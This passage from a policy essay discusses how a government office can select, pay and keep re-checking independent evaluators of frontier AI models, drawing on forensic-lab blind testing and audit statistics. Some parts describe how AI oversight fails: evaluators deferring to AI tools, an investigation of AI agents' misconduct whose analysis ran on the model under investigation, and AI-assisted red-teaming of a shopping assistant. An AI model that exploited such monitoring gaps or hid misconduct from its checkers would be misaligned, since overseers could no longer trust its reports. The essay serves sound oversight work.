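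Audit firms want rules about who may do this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could keep the same promise under the Accord through assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' own work. Desai is also wary of firms checking controls they helped to design. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), A-LIGN's Sullivan argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

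The prices in Gujarat support that argument, but these firms would also profit from the rules they propose. Requiring accreditation would favour firms that already have it over nonprofits that understand the models better. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system.

The AI companies accept that their current arrangements are provisional. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to embed evaluators, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic says that no funding model is settled yet and that it would like state or pooled funds to pay in the long run.

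A large parent company can make an evaluator look more independent than it is. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in revenue. But Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, could depend on Anthropic far more heavily. The 10% and 15% limits can also make a small nonprofit look less independent than it is. If it worked only for the Accord's six companies and each paid the same, each would provide about 17% of its income, so it would exceed both limits however carefully it behaved. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold for this reason.

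In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners say that evaluators should not belong to AI companies, have other significant business with them or accept rewards that depend on the findings. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to have funding that continues after an unflattering report. If Accenture also does significant business with Anthropic outside the evaluations, the partnership would fail the condition on other business.

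Some sceptics think money is part of the problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who pays for the evaluators' work. Critics in the same article compare the present system, in which AI companies write the rules, to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis.

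Others distrust the evaluators themselves. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and whose supporters generally want to slow AI development for fear of human extinction. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators over these ties. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland) reports that the ties had threatened to make outside evaluators unacceptable to Trump. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

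Sacks's complaint is about method, and changing who pays wouldn't answer it. Good results on planted flaws and known-answer cases would.

The complaint about ideology is a claim about bias, so the office can treat it the same way as capture. Suppose an evaluator with these ties has a 30% chance of reporting "high risk" whatever the tests showed. The weight of a "high risk" report then drops from 16 to about 2.6, but a "low risk" report keeps its full 4.75. So an all-clear deserves more trust from an evaluator who worries about extinction than from one the company pays, and the reverse is true of warnings.

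That is an argument for hiring one of each. The table assumes that their errors are otherwise independent and that 30% of models are high-risk.

| Evaluator paid by the company | Evaluator inclined to worry | Chance that the model is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Low risk" | "Low risk" | 4% |
| "Low risk" | "High risk" | 33% |
| "High risk" | "Low risk" | 59% |
| "High risk" | "High risk" | 95% |

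The second row is the disagreement everyone would expect, and the office would learn almost nothing from it. The third would be surprising and a good reason to stop and look again.

### Remedies, and who judges the judges

Each of the main remedies moves some of the power away from the company, and gives it to somebody who also needs checking.

| Remedy | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who judges the judges |
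|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | The company, from a list | The company | Accreditation bodies, which review each other |
| Licensing | The company, among licence holders | Usually the company | The licensing authority |
| Pooled funding | The fund or the company | All companies, by a levy, or insurers | Whoever runs the fund |
| Random assignment | A lottery | Best if a fund does | Whoever keeps the list and runs the re-checks |
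| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | Legislators, courts and foreign counterparts |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, on standard terms | Undecided | A new "auditor of auditors" |

Accreditation has the most developed rules. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish standards for firms that certify management systems (ISO/IEC 17021-1), with extra rules for certifying AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42006), and for the accreditation bodies that approve these firms (ISO/IEC 17011). Accreditation bodies also examine each other under international agreements. These checks can show that a firm keeps records, trains its staff and manages conflicts of interest, but they don't measure its hit rate. A certificate for a company's management system is also no evidence that its model is harmless. Sullivan sees accreditors as keeping everyone to the right rules, since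 buyers will always doubt a business that the client pays.

Accreditation and licensing can both fail, as they did in Gujarat. The auditors there had the required degrees and certificates, and the regulator could revoke the certificates, but 29% of readings were still false passes. The threat of revocation was weak because nobody was checking the readings. Accreditation or a licence probably still helps exclude people with no relevant skill, but the authority needs a way to find out which holders are doing bad work.

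The TÜVs, Germany's inspection associations, grew out of groups that boiler owners set up in the nineteenth century to prevent explosions. An article in Tech Policy Press recommends them as a model for AI, so that trusted institutions are in place before the first disaster. But boiler owners were likely to be near their boilers during an explosion, while an AI company may bear little of the harm its model causes. Legislation could create demand for inspectors without relying on companies' fear of being harmed themselves. Commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a market for verification outside the AI companies. But a larger market doesn't help much if the companies still choose their own evaluators.

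Pooled funding stops an evaluator from depending on a single company, but the evaluator then depends on the fund. If the six companies ran the fund together, an evaluator who offended one of them might lose work from all six. The fund therefore needs managers whom the companies can't dismiss, and rules that set its income in advance. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting insurers pay, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. That works for ordinary accidents, but an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy. An insurer that has promised to pay at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a biological attack would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion.

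Government evaluators don't depend on clients, but they may feel pressure to please a minister. Policy can also change quickly. Trump dismissed AI dangers as "a hoax" and within weeks endorsed outside evaluators. An agency whose budget depends on one administration's support may become as cautious as a firm with one client. Having evaluators from several countries test the same model would be a partial check, and Brundage and colleagues report that such a joint exercise began in 2025.

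Brundage and colleagues combine several remedies. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is roughly the best current practice, and the highest, which nobody can yet achieve, could rule out serious deception by the company. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company, and people moving between companies and auditors would face a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for lenient auditors. A nonprofit would oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect and discipline financial auditors. The nonprofit would set standards subject to government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

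The proposal doesn't choose a payment model, citing limited evidence on the alternatives. It aims for progress on this by the end of 2026. Anthropic still pays Accenture directly. Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose business would grow under the plan. The paper says that not every author endorses every claim.

Each added layer of oversight also needs overseeing, so the chain can end only with someone whose work others can test. In Gujarat, it ended with samples of air or water that a second laboratory could measure. A government could test an "auditor of auditors" in a similar way, by having a willing evaluator submit a deliberately poor report on a model with a planted flaw and seeing whether the oversight body noticed. If the body approved the report, the public would have some reason to doubt every evaluator it had approved.

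The biology office can do much of this without waiting for new institutions, because it does its own hiring. It can choose two evaluators by lot from the candidates who passed its tests, pay them a flat fee from its own budget, and bar them from working for the AI company for a year afterwards. It can ask a university laboratory that sells no evaluations to re-check a fifth of their work. If the company also sends a "low risk" report from the auditor it hired under the Accord, the office should ask how the company chose that auditor and how many others it approached first. If it gets no good answers, it should give the report a weight nearer 1 than 4.75.

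## Keep re-checking the evaluators you chose

The biology office has tested its candidates, drawn two by lot and paid them from its own budget, but what it knows about them will go out of date. A score on known-answer cases shows how one person did on one task at one time. A year later, the office may need to evaluate a model that controls laboratory equipment, although it tested its virologists on judging written advice. Evaluators also tire of repetitive work, learn to recognise the tests, and may start handing cases to an assistant or an AI model.

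Small losses add up. If one good evaluator in ten slips every six months and nobody notices, only about half of the good ones will still be good after three years. The office can catch much of this with a routine:

1. Hide known-answer cases in the live work, at about 5% of each evaluator's load.
2. Have a second evaluator redo a random sample every month without seeing the first verdicts.
3. Change who re-checks whom every few months, and move evaluators between subjects and AI companies.
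4. Write into the contract which results will suspend or remove an evaluator.
5. Let anyone who fails appeal to a specialist who wrote none of the cases.

Rotating evaluators is the weakest of these measures on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not stop the false passes. With rotation, the office also loses an evaluator who knows a company's systems. It loses less by changing the re-checkers, which also keeps pairs from going easy on each other.

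### Hidden tests in forensic laboratories

Laboratories do better on tests they know about. *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared announced test samples with secret ones. Laboratories got unacceptable results on 4.5% of the announced samples and 17.7% of the secret ones, though Parsons and colleagues thought most of the differences were too small to matter to patients. About 60% of laboratories made special efforts on the announced samples. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study of forensic laboratories that found the same pattern, with more missed detections and more false detections on disguised samples.

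The Houston Forensic Science Center, which hides fake cases among its real ones, has much better results. It submitted 973 fake cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018. Analysts had finished 901 of them by then, all satisfactorily. They had recognised 51 as tests, and another 40 were firearms checks that the examiners knew were part of the exercise. The remaining 810 secret tests produced no failures, so by the 3/n rule the true failure rate on cases like these is probably below about 0.4%.

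But a "satisfactory" result did not have to be a right answer. *Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 of the center's secret cases up to June 2021, in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. They never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but they called 74% of the true non-matches and 31% of the true matches inconclusive. The center accepts such answers because damaged evidence sometimes can't settle the question, and it deliberately chose hard cases. A virologist could also avoid errors by answering "the evidence does not show" whenever a case looks difficult, so the office should count undecided answers separately.

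Convincing fakes are hard to make. Houston's analysts spotted tests because the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, because they recognised a gun from the center's own collection, or because the custody record named the quality staff. The staff began writing messily or with the wrong hand. The center also gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a test and fines analysts $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts must give their reasons, which helps the staff make better fakes. One examiner guessed right because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The office could offer a similar reward, and should exclude from the score any case that an evaluator has recognised.

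Hidden cases can also reveal faults outside the evaluator's judgement. In one Houston test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work, and the center added another check. The office might similarly discover that a virologist's "unsound" verdicts were getting lost before they reached the final report.

The fakes are mostly cheap. In 2018 Houston spent almost nothing on supplies for most sections, but $28,901 on toxicology, where announced tests cost $1,765. Labour costs more, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that the work needs at least two full-time staff. *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a legal study of the programme, reports that Houston managed without a substantial budget increase but that smaller laboratories would struggle. It also describes case managers, who handle communication between the people requesting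 tests and the analysts, as necessary. The office would need a case manager so that the virologists receive every case, real or fake, from the same person.

An assessment organisation may examine only four systems a year, so nobody can hide dozens of test cases in its work. The office could arrange for one flaw to be planted in each system, with one person at the AI company knowing about it, and reveal the flaw before anyone publishes. An organisation with a 70% chance of finding each flaw would miss all four less than 1% of the time, compared with 41% for one with a 20% chance.

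### How many cases to redo

If a virologist cuts corners on 10% of cases, redoing 20 cases chosen at random catches at least one bad case about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Redoing five catches at least one about 41% of the time.

The virologist's total workload hardly affects these figures. Redoing 20 cases out of 200 gives an 89% chance, and redoing 20 out of 20,000 gives 88%. A rule to redo 5% of the work therefore checks more than enough cases for someone who judges thousands a month, but too few for someone who judges 100. Redoing five cases a month gives the same 88% chance after four months.

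The second evaluator will miss some bad work too. The table gives the chance of catching at least one bad case when 10% of cases are bad.

| Cases redone | Second evaluator notices all bad cases | Notices 80% | Notices 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 81% | 64% |
| 40 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

A second evaluator who notices 80% of errors is nearly as useful as a perfect one, and a few extra cases make up the difference. The bigger problem is that evaluators who cut corners usually still reach the right verdict. If 20% of the advice is flawed and a bored virologist marks 10% of cases "sound" without checking them, only 2% of their verdicts will be wrong. Comparing verdicts on 20 cases would then expose the virologist only 33% of the time, even with a perfect second evaluator. So the office should ask for a line or two of reasoning on each case,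 and the second evaluator should read it after reaching a verdict.

The second evaluator may also dispute good work. If they dispute 5% of sound verdicts, a careful virologist has a 64% chance of at least one dispute in 20 cases, so a single dispute means little. If the office acted only on three or more disputes, it would wrongly flag 8% of careful virologists and catch only 46% of those who do bad work on 10% of cases, assuming the second evaluator notices 80% of the bad work. Waiting three months and acting on six or more disputes in 60 cases would still flag about 8% of the careful virologists but catch 78% of the others. A third specialist who settles each dispute would help more, if the office can find one.

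A second evaluator should not see the first verdict. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, firearms examiners normally see a colleague's conclusion before they check it. When the center hid the first conclusion, the two examiners disagreed in 8 of 40 cases. In the center's secret test cases, where the second examiner could usually see the first conclusion, it documented one such disagreement between 2018 and mid-2021. These were different sets of cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many ordinary second opinions are not independent.

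### Removal and appeal

With ten hidden known-answer cases a month, the office has 30 results per virologist each quarter. It could act when a virologist gets fewer than 20 right. A virologist who is still right 80% of the time would score below 20 in about 3% of quarters, and one who had slipped to 60% would do so in 71%.

Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely. Over 12 quarters, a virologist who never got worse would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once. After a failure, the office should therefore stop assigning the virologist new cases and give them a longer test with fresh material. It should remove only those who fail that test too.

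Houston's experience also shows why evaluators need a way to appeal. Every unexpected result there came from a mistake in preparing the test, not from the analysis. In one case the staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst who reported both drugs was right. Each appeal uses up a hidden case because the evaluator has to be shown it, so the office should keep spares.

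### Evaluators who hand their judgement to AI

Evaluators can now easily use AI to do their judging for them. Contractors rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, on projects that can include more than 10,000 people. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several contractors had lost this work because they had used AI to do it. One said that people "are let go for it all the time". Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) had already described contractors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, doing the same. It also mentioned a former rater's complaint of getting two minutes for work that needed 15, the kind of deadline that encourages people to delegate.

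OpenAI's contractors also check each other. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers from using AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern. Even a good reviewer will suspect many innocent people. If 10% of raters use AI, and a reviewer suspects 80% of those who do and 10% of those who don't, more than half of the suspects will be innocent.

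The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since that would help people who cheat avoid detection. That is sensible, but it makes a fair appeal nearly impossible. The office could instead ask the virologist, in a room with no computer, to explain the verdicts in three of their own cases. Someone who did the work can usually explain them, and the office doesn't have to reveal what made it suspicious.

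Another contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random, or deliberately choosing the worst ones. Hidden cases catch this easily. A rater who picks at random between two answers has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, and one who always picks the worse answer will get almost none right.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, had about 1,300 transcripts to study, most of them very long. They say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand, so even checking samples was difficult. Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators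 expect that others remain. Greenblatt later described the output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones).

To their credit, the investigators said all this and tested some of their tools. For example, they ran a small known-answer test of their method for reconstructing when agents acted, checking it against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. But the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was itself under investigation. If that model tends to overlook some kind of misconduct, it could do so both in its own actions and in its analysis for the investigators.

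A person with the final say may still defer to the AI instead of judging for themselves. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing*, had 71 students look for failures in an AI shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it. One AI agent proposed attacks, a second flagged and classified failures, and a third drafted the reports. With help, the share of attacks the students counted as successful rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the share of exchanges they rated as high or critical in severity rose from 14% to 43%. Where the AI flagged a failure, the students' classification matched the AI's 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

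These were mostly beginners in a classroom, and the AI may often have been right. But nobody independently checked which attacks had worked, so the higher success rate may partly reflect what the AI counted as a failure. The shopping assistant and its AI checkers were also both from Google's Gemini 2.5 model family.

### Whether the office has chosen the person or the tool

If a virologist will use AI tools on the job, the office should test them with those tools, because a test without them measures something different from the work it will get. The test should show what the person adds, so the useful cases are those the tool gets wrong. The office can run the tool on its known-answer cases, pick 20 pieces of flawed advice that the tool rates as sound, and mix them with cases it gets right. A virologist who corrects 12 of the 20 and rarely overrules the tool when it is right is contributing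 judgement. One who corrects two is mostly approving the tool's answers, so by choosing that person the office has in effect selected the tool.

That may be acceptable if the tool is good, since the office could use it directly and save the fee. But it is harmful when the office believes it has two independent opinions. Suppose the first virologist and the re-checker use the same AI model, and its mistakes cause half of the bad verdicts. The re-checker repeats those mistakes, and so notices 40% of bad cases instead of 80%. The chance that 20 redone cases expose at least one bad verdict then falls from 81% to 56%.

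A ban on language models makes sense for raters hired for their own opinions. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, says its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes people from a project once it confirms a breach. Under a ban, evaluators who search thousands of transcripts would have to leave most of them unread. The office should require these evaluators to declare the model, its version and what they used it for, and should retest the evaluators whenever the tool changes. Park and colleagues interviewed industry practitioners, one of whom already describes the job as managing red-teaming agents. The practitioners wanted to know how current the agents' attacks were and why the agents chose them. Evaluators who handle secret biological information also need a tool that runs on approved machines.

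### Signs that an evaluator is slipping

The easiest warning sign to spot is a long run of reports without adverse findings. If 30% of models have a serious flaw and an evaluator finds 70% of those flaws, it will produce ten clean reports in a row about 9% of the time. If only 5% of models have one, it will do so about 70% of the time, so the run is very weak evidence of a problem. Penalising evaluators for clean runs would tempt honest ones to invent flaws, so the office should instead test the evaluator on a system with a planted flaw.

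Rising agreement with the client company is harder to interpret, because the company may be getting better at assessing its own models. The office can ask evaluators to record a verdict before they read the company's view, then count how many verdicts they change afterwards and in which direction. It can also attach a mistaken company opinion to a few of the hidden test cases whose answers are already known. A virologist who reaches the right verdict alone and abandons it after reading that opinion is deferring to the company.

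Identical wording across many reports suggests that evaluators are copying or that an AI model is writing the reports. Standard forms also produce identical wording, so the office should compare the passages that explain each verdict. Two virologists who use the same unusual phrase about different protocols probably share a source. Timing records also help, since nobody can read a 20-page protocol carefully in two minutes.

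Results that others can't repeat are the most serious warning sign, but they can come from a patch to the model as well as from a careless evaluator. One practitioner in Park and colleagues' study wanted to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. That requires the evaluator to save the full sequence of prompts and the company to keep the exact version of the model. If other people could repeat 18 of an evaluator's 20 findings on the saved versions last year but only 11 of 20 this year, patches can't explain the drop.
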